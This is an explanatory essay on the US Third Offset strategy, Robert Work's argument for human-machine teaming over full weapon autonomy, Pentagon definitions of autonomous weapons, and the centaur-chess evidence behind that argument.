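# The Third Offset strategy and the choice between human-machine teaming and full autonomy in US defense planning

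## Offset strategies, battle networks and degrees of human control

The Third Offset was a US Department of Defense initiative that ran from 2014 to 2017. It aimed to offset Chinese and Russian military advances, chiefly by pairing people with artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems. Robert Work, the Deputy Secretary of Defense who promoted it, wanted machines to help soldiers and commanders make better decisions, and expected authoritarian rivals to automate those decisions entirely. American defense planners have argued ever since about how much authority machines should have in finding, choosing and attacking targets.

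An offset strategy is a way to deter a large opponent without matching the size of its forces. *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015) described it as a combination of superior technology with new ways to organize and fight. The aim is deterrence by denial, in which the opponent holds back because it expects its attack to fail. A new weapon is therefore only part of an offset. Troops also need a doctrine for using it, and the opponent has to see enough of it to lose confidence in its attack.

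### The first two offsets

In the 1950s the Soviet Union had advantages in numbers and geography along the border between East and West Germany. The United States responded with battlefield nuclear weapons, which engineers had learned to make very small. Work's example was the Davy Crockett, a nuclear munition about the size of a football. The Army planned to give battalion commanders the weapon and the authority to fire it, a plan Work dated to 1956 and called "a scary thought". The Army also split each division into five battle groups that could scatter to avoid an atomic strike and then regroup. By Work's account, it abandoned this structure in 1961 because the available technology could not support it.

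The first offset weakened once the Soviet Union reached parity in strategic nuclear weapons, the long-range arms with which each side threatened the other's homeland. A small nuclear strike in Germany might now escalate to general nuclear war, and American leaders doubted that the threat of such a strike was still believable. Soviet generals had meanwhile changed their plan of attack. They would send successive waves against a single point in NATO's line, accept the destruction of the first waves, and push fast-moving groups deep into NATO's rear. They calculated that NATO would not dare to use its battlefield nuclear weapons once Soviet units were there.

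In 1973 the Pentagon set up the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program to find another answer. According to Work, the United States could either make nuclear weapons more usable, with tiny warheads or neutron bombs, or build conventional weapons accurate enough to destroy a tank without a nuclear warhead. The department's leaders chose precision, and the microprocessor made it practical. Sadler (2016), in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*, counts stealth technology as the other half of this second offset.

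Precision strikes also depended on finding the tanks while they were still far behind the front. Assault Breaker, a demonstration that Work dated to 1977, combined sensors that could locate distant armored columns with missiles that could reach them. Soviet officers called this combination a reconnaissance-strike complex, and they held a large exercise based on what they thought Assault Breaker could do. Within five years, Work said, the head of the Soviet General Staff had concluded that conventional guided weapons could stop a Soviet offensive as effectively as tactical nuclear weapons.

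Work also credited the second offset with helping to end the Cold War. That claim deserves some caution, since he was arguing for a third offset at the time and the Soviet Union had many other problems. A more modest claim is that a demonstration changed an opponent's planning without a war. Pentagon officials set out to repeat that effect, and they reused the name of the 1973 program for their own study.

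### Why the advantage was running out by 2014

Guided-weapons parity means that an opponent can fire as many missiles as the United States, as far and as accurately. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's director of net assessment, predicted in 1993 that opponents would reach this parity and that it would "change the game". Work argued in 2015 that two large states were spending heavily to reach rough parity, while the Pentagon had spent 14 years concentrating on wars in the Middle East. He dated the end of unchallenged American power to the start of China's land reclamation in the South China Sea in December 2013 and Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014.

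Parity was especially awkward for the United States because its forces have to cross an ocean before they can fight. Planners distinguished between "anti-access" weapons, long-range missiles that keep ships and aircraft from entering a region, and "area denial" weapons, which make it hard to operate there once forces have arrived. American forces would have to overcome both while under cyberattack and electronic jamming. Sadler, a US Navy captain, singled out China's antiship ballistic missiles and argued that deterrence weakens if the United States stands to lose more by intervening, because rivals will think intervention less likely and take more risks.

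The evidence for this was uneven. Work pointed to Russian missile strikes in Syria from surface ships, submarines and bombers, which showed that Russia had such weapons but not that it could hold off an American fleet. The stronger evidence came from eastern Ukraine, where Ukrainian commanders reported that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes of their switching on a radio. Russian units were evidently finding and striking targets very fast. Sadler's article adds little independent support on parity itself, because it relies on Work's speech for the claim that Marshall's day had arrived.

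In the 1970s, American planners were confident that the Soviet Union could not follow them into advanced information technology. By the time of the Third Offset, commercial firms were driving the development of AI, so everybody would be able to buy it, and Work warned against counting on a lasting lead.

### From a satellite to a missile

A battle network is the set of linked sensors, command posts and weapons through which a force finds, decides on and strikes its targets. The kill chain is the sequence of steps that the network carries out, from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Suppose that a hostile destroyer is at sea, far from any American ship. A strike on it might go like this:

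1. A radar satellite passes over and records a stretch of ocean. An analyst can search the image, or software can mark the returns that look like ships. This first choice settles what gets a second look.
2. One return might be the destroyer or might be a container ship. Software can compare its size and radio emissions with a library of known vessels, and an analyst can accept the match, reject it or never see it.
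3. The ship keeps moving. At 30 knots it covers 15 nautical miles in half an hour, so the network must keep it in view. A person or a program chooses which drone or satellite looks next.
4. A commander decides whether to attack, considering the orders in force, the law of war and any civilian vessels nearby. A program could also make this decision, by applying conditions that people wrote in advance.
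5. Staff officers pick an aircraft and a number of missiles. Software can suggest the pairing or simply assign it.
6. The crew fires. The missile flies to where the destroyer ought to be by then and switches on its own seeker. If several ships are in view, the missile's software determines which one it hits.
7. Sensors observe the result, and a person or a program judges whether a second strike is necessary.

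Delegation here means giving a machine authority to make a decision that a person used to make. It can happen at any of the seven steps, and a force can delegate one step while keeping a person at the next. Robert Work sketched such a mixture for the last step. In his example, seven missiles attack a group of warships. One flies high, records how the ships defend themselves, and reports anything that is missing from its library. A learning machine works out a response at machine speed, and the human mission commander then uses it to adjust the next salvo of seven missiles.

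Planners often discuss timing in combat using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a cycle in which each side takes in what is happening, makes sense of it, chooses a response and carries it out. The side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed.

Sadler argued that staying ahead of an opponent's loop requires machines that attack at increasing speed, "which diminishes direct human control". On this argument, machines need more authority because people decide too slowly. Sadler also had a separate reason for autonomy. An enemy can jam or exploit the radio link between a weapon and its operator, so a weapon that depends less on the link is harder to disable. The two arguments lead to different designs, because someone persuaded only by the second could keep a person at every step where the link still works.

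### Three classes of weapon and three places in the loop

The official American definitions are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. In June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to update the directive. Its definitions distinguish weapons by who selects the target. The department defines "target selection" as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

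A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". This class allows a great deal of automation. Software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the missile in its last seconds, as long as the operator still decides what to attack. A specific target group has to be a particular set of things, such as one flotilla, rather than a type of target. In the example above, an operator could select "the three warships in this morning's image" but not "any destroyer of this model".

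Once activated, an autonomous weapon can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is one designed so that an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. These definitions don't mention AI, and they cover some weapons from the 1980s. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on the subject at the Pentagon, give two examples in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*: the Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's close-in gun for shooting down missiles. Both can detect and fire at an incoming threat faster than any person could. A sailor supervising the gun can stop it but may have only seconds to notice that something is wrong.

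The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed drones. Mines are the oddest exclusion, because a sea mine explodes when any ship triggers its sensor, without an operator choosing the target.

Journalists, academics and many officials use a different vocabulary. A person is *in the loop* if each engagement needs their approval, *on the loop* if they can only stop an engagement, and *out of the loop* if they neither approve nor stop engagements. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these terms to the Pentagon's classes.

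| Pentagon class | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation | Loop term usually paired with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Varies; with some missiles, nothing after launch | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watch and stop an engagement | On the loop |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Neither approve nor stop an engagement | Out of the loop |

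The pairing is only approximate, as Tan points out in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and the mismatch differs from row to row.

A "fire and forget" missile homes in on its target without further help from the crew. The Pentagon classes it as semi-autonomous, and the Congressional Research Service accordingly lists it under "in the loop". Yet the operator may have selected a flotilla and left the missile to hit one ship in it, and cannot intervene after launch. The Pentagon relies on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that when the seeker switches on, it has only the selected targets in view. Tan describes how this could go wrong on land. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is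 unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one, because a person approved the attack on the formation but not on any particular tank in its new position.

The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, also fits the categories poorly, but for the opposite reason. It can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final call to attack or abort, which puts a person in the loop. The directive's wording allows this confusion because it defines autonomous weapons by whether they can select targets, and semi-autonomous weapons by whether they are intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. An outsider who inspects an Altius therefore cannot tell which rule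 its crew follows.

The example in the last row is the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that seeks out and destroys enemy radar transmitters. Tan considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, and "out of the loop" seems to fit, although the phrase wrongly suggests that no person made the decision. A commander chose when to launch the drone and over what area. American policy attaches great weight to this earlier choice. Every weapon under the directive must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in a separate note that a commander can satisfy this by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. An American official's promise of human judgment therefore does not include keeping a person in the loop.

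Both vocabularies also start late in the kill chain, when someone is about to use a weapon. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish between deciding to begin an operation, choosing targets during it, and using a particular weapon. They place software that recommends targets in the second stage and do not count it as a weapon system, because people then decide whether to proceed. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande disagree in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. They argue that software that combines sensor feeds, picks targets and determines when to strike can meet the directive's test just as a drone can, and that the definition should cover it.

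Horowitz and Kahn's reading fits the directive's current text better, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. But the destroyer example shows why Bondar and Mande are worried. Software could find, identify and track the ship and propose the missile, and an officer could confirm by pressing a button. The missile would be semi-autonomous and the officer would be in the loop, even if everything the officer knew about the ship came from the software.

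## Robert Work's case for human-machine teaming, 2014–2017

Robert Work returned to the Pentagon as Deputy Secretary of Defense on May 1, 2014, with a fairly clear idea of his plans. After 27 years in the Marine Corps, he had joined a Washington think tank whose wargames pitted American forces against a fictional power resembling a rising China. In January 2014, while running another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, he and Shawn Brimley published a report on preparing for war in a "robotic age". According to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND Corporation study by Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021), the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, then convinced him that autonomy should be a key part of any new offset.

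Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel made the Third Offset effort official on November 15, 2014, under the name Defense Innovation Initiative. He expected new systems, combined with new ways of using them, to produce an offset, but he did not commit to any technology. Work was more specific. In his fullest account, a speech on December 14, 2015, he said the recurring theme in the Pentagon's studies was "human-machine collaboration and combat teaming".

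### Five building blocks

Work listed five kinds of technology and presented them as a hypothesis for the Pentagon to test.

1. Learning machines find patterns in more data than analysts can read. Work hoped they would give early warning of operations like Russia's takeover of Crimea, which soldiers without insignia carried out before Western governments understood what was happening. A program called Coherence Out of Chaos already sorted satellite data and pointed analysts to the parts worth a closer look.
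2. Human-machine collaboration uses machines to help a person decide. In the F-35 fighter, software combines the sensor feeds and shows the pilot a view in every direction inside the helmet. Work also cited a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters and machines.
3. Assisted human operations give people better equipment, such as exoskeletons, wearable electronics and heads-up displays. Work compared these to the warning a car sounds when it drifts out of its lane. He excluded "enhanced" operations, such as genetically modifying soldiers, which he feared rivals would pursue.
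4. Human-machine combat teaming puts crewed and uncrewed systems on the same mission. The Army's Apache helicopter could work with the Gray Eagle drone, and the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft with the Triton drone, which watches a wide area and shows the P-8 where to search. Work wanted one mission commander to direct a whole swarm, in place of several operators for each drone.
5. Network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons keep working under cyberattack and jamming. Engineers were modifying the Small Diameter Bomb, for example, so that it could fly without GPS.

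When Work summed up the list a few minutes later, he called the fifth item "autonomous weapons". He may have been speaking loosely, but he used the same term a year later at an event recorded in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), where he gave missile defense as an example. Pentagon policy classifies a missile defense system that chooses its own targets as autonomous, but the modified bomb as semi-autonomous, because an operator picks its target.

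Work justified the fifth item by citing jamming, but overcoming jamming does not require a weapon to choose its own targets. In *Interview with Greg Grant* (Manea, 2025), Grant, who was Work's special assistant, describes a current example. A Ukrainian drone pilot taps a target on a screen, and software on the drone locks on and guides it the rest of the way, so jamming the radio link no longer saves the target. Grant thinks the war has shown that Work was right to push early for autonomy. It has certainly supported the push for cheap drones, but in this example a person still selects the target.

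### Panels, demonstrations and the end of the label

Work ran the initiative through two groups. The Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel met every quarter and brought together 15 to 20 senior people from the armed services, the regional commands and the intelligence agencies. The Breakfast Club, made up of colonels and their civilian equivalents, met twice a month at 8:30 a.m. Ylli Bajraktari, one of Work's aides, told Gentile and colleagues that at first about a third of the club believed in the Third Offset, a third came because they were ordered to, and the rest were skeptics who wanted to learn more.

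The panel supervised three demonstration projects. One used AI to help analysts exploit satellite images and counter North Korea's long-range missiles. Another was Project Maven, which Work founded in April 2017 to process drone video. The third was an experimental command post in Colorado Springs for defending American satellites, which Work thought best illustrated his idea of human-machine teaming. In *People, Not Tech* (2016), an interview with the defense news site Breaking Defense, he called it the first real organizational product of the Third Offset. Learning machines would determine what was happening to the satellites and display it, and a commander would order the machines to move or rearrange the surviving satellites.

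Two offices looked for equipment. Work's second boss, Ashton Carter, opened the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental in Silicon Valley to buy from firms that rarely sold to the military, and its contracts took about 60 days. When Navy SEALs wanted to protect the first person through a door, the unit found five engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who built a small drone that could enter a room and map it, which led to a $1.5 million contract. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which Carter had created in 2012, looked for new uses for existing weapons. It adapted the SM-6, an anti-aircraft missile, so that it could also sink ships. The office's budget grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016.

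Work told his 2015 audience to expect roughly $12 billion to $15 billion in the 2017 budget for wargames, experiments and demonstrations. He acknowledged at Brookings a year later that the Pentagon had not budgeted the money to keep the resulting projects going. The omission was deliberate, because Carter wanted the next administration to choose its own priorities. As a result, Work's successors could end a project by not funding it.

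The armed services were the main source of resistance. General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the RAND researchers that Work thought the services cared too much about the size of their forces. A retired officer who had worked on Navy budgets answered that the Navy had to keep its existing fleet running and could not redesign it without giving up some missions.

Work left in July 2017. James Mattis, the new Secretary of Defense, agreed with many of the Third Offset's ideas but told Selva that it was a method for getting new capabilities, not a strategy. Work's successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the panel once. The panel last met in the summer of 2018, and the Breakfast Club also ended.

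Gentile and colleagues still judge the initiative a success in changing how the Pentagon thought. The 2018 National Defense Strategy named China and Russia as strategic competitors, language the Obama White House had resisted, and listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies. But the study relies heavily on interviews with people who ran the initiative, several of whom credit it for the 2018 strategy. Russia's seizure of Crimea and China's military buildup would have given any new administration reason to change course. Gentile and colleagues concede that the shift might have happened anyway, and that the Third Offset produced nothing in its short life that offset Chinese or Russian forces. The evidence is better for a smaller achievement: Carter made the Strategic Capabilities Office permanent in 2016, and Shanahan did the same for the Silicon Valley unit in 2018.

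### Critics of the strategy

Brimley, who moderated the 2015 event, relayed an objection he had been hearing inside and outside the Pentagon, that enthusiasts for new technology were putting technology first and forgetting about readiness, personnel and the human nature of war. Work replied that every great power between the world wars could get tanks, radios and aircraft, but Germany combined them into a new way of fighting. *Centaur Army*, a November 2015 Breaking Defense article on Work's ideas, pointed out that France had more tanks than Germany in 1940, and better-armored ones, but did not put radios in them.

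The example supports Work's claim that new technology needs a new concept for using it. It also supports the skeptics' case, because in 2015 the Pentagon had a list of technologies and was still asking the services for the concepts. Work and his aide Grant disagree about the strategy's emphasis. Work told Breaking Defense that anybody who said the Third Offset was about technology had "got to be crazy". Grant told Manea that the focus was primarily technological, and rightly so, because American forces would be outnumbered near China and could hardly rely on fighting spirit.

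Other critics said that the Third Offset was not a real military strategy because it had no theory of victory, an account of how these technologies would win a particular war. Work admitted at Brookings that "we don't know the destination", and explained that the earlier offsets had been easier to plan because there was only one opponent. Grant answers that the Third Offset was never supposed to be a military strategy, but a competitive one, meant to make the Pentagon concentrate on China and Russia. That fairly describes what Work's panels did, but Work also wanted deterrence by denial, which requires working out how the opponent's attack would fail.

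Work himself pointed out that rivals could be fast followers, buying the same commercial AI and copying whatever the Pentagon did with it. He said he was "okay with that" as long as the United States was a fast leader, and planned to reveal some capabilities to deter opponents while hiding others for use in war. That plan is harder to carry out with software than with tanks and missiles. Paul Scharre, a military analyst who had worked with him, told Breaking Defense that software can be copied without limit. Work later added that you can learn something about a Russian tank by watching it cross Red Square, but that only battle reveals what an opponent's AI can do. If so, an American AI system would do little to deter rivals until they had seen it, and then it might be easy to copy.

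Being a fast leader also depended on the Pentagon's bureaucracy, which Scharre considered the country's main disadvantage. By 2021, when Axios published *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"*, an article based on an interview with Work, the American lead in AI was much narrower than the country's long-standing lead in military technology generally.

### Why not automate everything?

Work believed that if rivals could get the same technology, a lasting American advantage would have to come from people. He also thought that only people should decide to kill, and he expected authoritarian states to automate their forces because they distrusted their own soldiers.

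Work stated his moral belief that the use of lethal force should be a human decision, but he did not argue for it. Someone who holds this belief firmly would keep people in charge even if that put their military at a disadvantage. Work never had to say whether he would accept that disadvantage, because he also expected human-machine teams to win.

Work based his prediction about authoritarian states on two pieces of evidence. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, had said that Russia might soon create a fully robotic unit able to conduct operations independently. The Soviet Union had also planned to make its own battle network, the reconnaissance-strike complex, completely automatic. Work said at Brookings that American forces had built their battle network around people. Pilots returning from a mission used chat rooms to tell others what had surprised them and what to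 try next.

This is thin support for a claim about a whole type of government. Gerasimov was describing an ambition, the Soviet plan was decades old, and Work's only evidence about China was its heavy spending on robotics and autonomy. An authoritarian leader might also distrust a machine that acts without orders. Work partly addressed this last point in March 2016, when he told an audience that autonomous weapons might appeal to such regimes because they would concentrate the power to act in the hands of a few leaders, according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*. But one of the clearest examples of automation in his own 2015 speech was an Israeli system, so democracies under missile attack evidently automate too.

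Work's confidence in American personnel came largely from experience and anecdote. He told a story about early Cold War submariners who got bored on long patrols and built a machine that measured the electrical resistance of candies to find the ones with peanut butter inside. He also argued that young people who grow up with modern technology in a democracy are more creative than those who grow up with it under an authoritarian regime. But when a questioner asked whether the United States had any lasting advantage that China or Russia could not copy, Work claimed only that its people gave it "a marked advantage as we start". He said it would be a problem if rivals became better at letting junior leaders experiment and fail.

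Work also thought that competition might push authoritarian armies to give their people more initiative, which would make those armies more democratic and so help the United States in the long run. That may be true, but a rival that trusted its junior officers would no longer have the weakness that the rest of his argument relied on.

The argument is also missing a step. American officers could be better than Chinese officers and still be slower or less accurate than a Chinese machine working alone. To rule this out, Work needed the claim that a person and a machine together, which chess players call a centaur, beat either alone. Besides the chess tournament, he had one general reason for believing this. Automated systems use algorithms based on old data, he said in November 2015, while a thinking enemy keeps changing its strategy. But his own program was trying to fix that problem. Two projects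 at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, aimed to let aircraft work out a response to an unfamiliar radar or radio signal during the mission. Until then, pilots had to bring the signal home for specialists to study. The better such projects worked, the less a machine would need a person to help it adapt.

At Brookings, the journalist Sydney Freedberg asked about the opposite danger, that people would trust the machine too much, like drivers who follow their GPS into lakes. Researchers call this automation bias. Work said he had asked the Defense Science Board to study how learning machines could be corrupted or go wrong, and that the services should choose commanders who treat a machine's advice as a set of options. If commanders were only going to do what the machine told them, he added, the military might as well "go automatic". He did not explain how the services would recognize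 such commanders, or how even a good one could check the machine's options during a fast battle.

### Exceptions at machine speed

Work exempted some kinds of defense from the rule that people decide. Time was the reason in every case.

Work used Israel's Iron Dome as his example for missile defense. It calculates where each incoming rocket will land and does not fire at those that will hit empty ground. "The machine makes those decisions", Work said. A more extreme version is Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, which has had an automatic setting for heavy attacks since 1986. Once the crew switches it on, the system decides which threats to shoot at and how many missiles to use. Work imagined 60 missiles arriving at two or three times the speed of sound. At Mach 3 a missile covers about a kilometer per second, so if the ship detects all 60 at a distance of 30 kilometers,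 its crew has half a second for each.

Work argued that people react too slowly to fight off a determined cyberattack, so a learning machine has to do it. Electronic warfare posed a similar problem, because aircraft would need to respond to new signals during the mission. In many of these cases, the machine would only change a radio frequency or delete malicious software.

Work said in Breaking Defense that operators would tell the machine beforehand how much it could do on its own. He compared this to a car that brakes by itself to avoid a collision, and he accepted that the driver is "out of the loop" for those few seconds.

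The exceptions are reasonable, but they are hard to reconcile with the rule that only people decide on lethal force. A ship on its automatic setting could shoot down a crewed aircraft if its software mistook the aircraft for a threat. By December 2016 Work had made the rule more exact. He said at Brookings that a human would make every offensive decision to use lethal force, and that machines could act alone only in tightly prescribed defensive operations. The limit to defense mattered because attackers can also be short of time, so an exception based only on speed could have covered attacks too.

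For attacks, Work wanted machines to help people decide and act faster. He told Breaking Defense that a learning machine might automate the Air Force's laborious daily plan for matching aircraft to targets, so that the air commander could decide sooner. He told JFQ (2017), a military journal, that common data standards would let machines share information directly, which would help their operators act in time. A commander would still approve the attack, but software would do much of the preparation that staff officers used to do.

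### If a rival delegates more

On March 30, 2016, the columnist David Ignatius asked Work at a Washington Post event how the United States would counter an enemy that gave robots lethal authority. According to the Daily Herald, Work promised that the United States would not let a machine decide to kill. But he said it might face a competitor more willing to delegate, and that "we will have to make decisions on how we best can compete". AFP's *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016) took this as a hint that American policy could change. Breaking Defense's *DepSecDef On Boosted Humans & Robot Weapons* (2016) reported that Work "danced around" the question by talking about the difference between assisting soldiers and modifying them. AFP's reading is plausible, though Work did not say he would give up human control. In May he was still asking how the United States would respond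 if rivals' machines decided faster, even if they decided badly.

Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, was more worried. In August 2016 he told an Army conference that people and machines together might decide better than machines alone, as Work argued, but that he did not know "how long it will be true". Kendall described an Israeli experiment he had recently seen, as Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016) reported. A tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret, aimed its gun and waited for a person to pull the trigger. He said it would take nothing to automate the last step, and others would do it. Kendall expected rivals to be faster because they would worry less about killing civilians, so his argument did not depend on Work's theory about authoritarian distrust.

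Army leaders pushed back the same day. Patrick Murphy, the Army's second-ranking civilian, said the United States would not compromise its values because its enemies had different ones. General David Perkins, who ran the Army's training and doctrine, pointed out that no one can control an artillery shell once it leaves the gun, even if a school bus drives in front of it. The Army therefore checks beforehand where civilians are likely to be and writes rules about when to fire, and Perkins thought it could do the same for more autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesman added that Kendall had not proposed changing policy.

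Perkins had a good answer to the fear that autonomous weapons would be lawless, but neither he nor Murphy gave a reason to doubt Kendall's worry that careful forces would lose to careless ones. Kendall, however, gave no evidence of how much time the United States would lose by keeping a person in control of firing, or how often that delay would decide a fight. He also had reasons for caution, citing an image-recognition program that had described a baby with a toothbrush as a boy with a baseball bat, a mistake no person would make.

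### Seven missiles and a list of targets

Work's example of the seven missiles whose findings improve the next salvo shows how he expected people and machines to share an attack.

| Step | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Launch the first seven missiles at the group | A person, under Work's rule for offensive force |
| Fly one missile high to watch how the ships defend themselves | Work did not say; planners could set this before launch |
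| Recognize a defense that is missing from the missile's library, and report it | The missile's software |
| Work out a response | A learning machine on the network |
| Adjust the next salvo and order a change to the missiles' software | The mission commander, with the machine's advice |
| Launch the next seven | A person, under the same rule |
| Choose which ship each missile hits | Work did not say |

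The commander makes the final decision on the new tactic but depends on software for everything else. If the high missile fails to detect the new defense, or the learning machine analyzes it incorrectly, the commander is unlikely to find out before the next launch. Work said many people in the Pentagon doubted whether anyone could perfect such a network and protect it from attack. He believed careful design and defenses that learn would make it possible.

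A year later at Brookings, he used a story from the Pacific war to address the question of which ship to hit. The air group commander of the carrier Lexington told his pilots to attack a Japanese carrier if they found one, and otherwise a battleship, heavy cruiser, destroyer or auxiliary ship, in that order. Work said autonomous weapons would get the same kind of orders, so a human would still designate the targets. Under the Pentagon's definitions, however, listing ship types does not count as selecting a target, so a missile with the Lexington's orders would be an autonomous weapon.

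Work described something stricter in a May 2017 talk, reported in Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear* (2017). The weapon would get a list of five targets in order of priority. If it could not find them, it would have to dive into the ocean or destroy itself. Such a weapon is semi-autonomous if the targets are particular ships and autonomous if they are types of ship, and it isn't clear which he meant. In the same talk he said that the United States would not design weapons "that decide what target to hit". He had told The New York Times in October 2016 that when it came to life and death, "there will always be a man in the loop", in a passage excerpted in Perlongo's *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (2016). That promise was broader than the policy he described at Brookings, because nobody approves each shot when Aegis is on automatic.

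Work kept to this position after he left office. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that Work, who was by then helping to lead a federal commission on AI, argued against a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He said the American military would have no interest in an unsupervised killing machine. He also thought the proposed ban was so broad that it would outlaw software that helps people aim more precisely and avoid killing civilians.

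When Work left the Pentagon in July 2017, machines could choose which incoming missiles to shoot down, and he also wanted them to fight off jamming and cyberattacks. A person still had to decide on any attack, but could do so before launch and might give the weapon only a list of ship types to target. The speed argument had justified the exceptions for defense but had not changed the official rule for attack. Work's main evidence for the centaur framing was a chess tournament, and his confidence that American forces could keep that rule and still win depended on that framing.

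## Centaur chess and the evidence on human-machine teams

Chess was a sensible source of evidence for Work because players keep exact records and computers went from easy opponents to unbeatable ones within a single champion's career.

Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985 and beat them all, as he recalled in a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books. In 1996 he narrowly won a match against Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer. IBM then doubled Deep Blue's processing power, and in 1997 he lost the rematch to a machine that examined 200 million moves a second. Computers seemed to be good at exactly what people were bad at, so Kasparov wondered what would happen if the two played as partners.

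Garry Kasparov tried playing with a computer's help in León, Spain, in 1998, and called it "advanced chess". He and his opponent, the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, each had a PC beside the board, running chess software of his choice. They no longer had to worry about blunders, so they could concentrate on plans, although they had little time to consult the computer. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With computers they drew 3–3, because, Kasparov wrote, the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. The first centaur match therefore showed that a computer could close the gap between two people, but it didn't test whether either of them could beat a computer.

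### Two amateurs and three computers

A 2005 "freestyle" tournament tested human-machine teams on an internet server run by the chess software company ChessBase. Teams could use any mix of people and machines. About 50 teams from twenty countries entered the qualifier, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, and nine got through. Grandmasters and the leading computer teams joined them for the main event in June. Each side had 60 minutes per game, plus 15 seconds per move.

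The favorites included two entries of Hydra, a chess supercomputer with special-purpose chips, one running on 16 processors and the other on 32. Both went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The winners were Steven Cramton, a school sports coach, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator, both from New Hampshire. Their chess ratings were 1685 and just under 1400, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the field. They beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2.5 to 1.5 in the final. Spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them. He denied it in ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) and said the rules would have allowed it.

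Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary home computers, one of which belonged to Cramton's father, and mostly used two chess programs, Shredder and Fritz. For each move they worked roughly like this:

1. They picked a few candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from what the programs agreed on.
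2. Each of them took different candidates and explored where they led.
3. When one found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the programs' verdicts.
4. They chose, and sometimes overruled the machines.

In the decisive game, nearly every program's top choice on move 23 was a pawn push. The winning team moved the queen instead, because they thought it would force Dobrov's queen onto a worse square. A few moves later Fritz still rated Dobrov's position slightly better, but the team won. They knew how each program tended to misjudge certain positions, and they knew about the "horizon effect", in which a program misses whatever lies just beyond the depth of its search.

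Kasparov concluded that the process had mattered most. A "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer and strong players who used their computers less well.

Dobrov also had computers and a strong colleague to help him, which Work omits when he says the amateurs beat grandmasters and machines. The final was between two human-machine teams, so it can't show that such teams beat machines. Hydra's early exit is better evidence for that, but it covers only two machines in one tournament. The Pentagon would also have to do more under Kasparov's reading than under Work's, because if process decides the result, an expert officer with an excellent program can still lose, as the grandmasters did.

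Adam Elkus, then a doctoral student in computational social science, raised a similar difficulty in *Man, the Machine, and War*, an early assessment of Work's plan in War on the Rocks. Elkus thought full automation was "out of the question" because replacing people to make work easier tends to create new problems, though critics of the centaur idea sometimes want more automation. He traced that idea to J.C.R. Licklider, a computing pioneer who proposed in 1960 that people should set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work. Licklider's examples included planning a battle.

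Elkus's doubts were about putting human-machine teaming into practice. Cooperating with machines that adapt is hard, and limited human attention is again a constraint at the interface. The human and the machine each have to learn how the other works, and the military would have to put its doctrine into a form that a machine can process. Stephen had played hundreds of practice games on the server to try out a single opening. An officer would need comparable experience with a targeting program, and would need more whenever an update changed how the program behaved.

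### What became of the human half

The machines caught up quickly. In April 2006 a team that relied on Hydra won the second freestyle tournament, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006). Vasik Rajlich, a strong player assisted by a program he had written, came second. In June 2007 a 32-processor computer called Mission Control, playing without human help, came first among 112 entrants in the preliminary stage of the sixth event, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It finished sixth in the finals, which Rajlich won playing with his wife Iweta, an expert on one of the main openings, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

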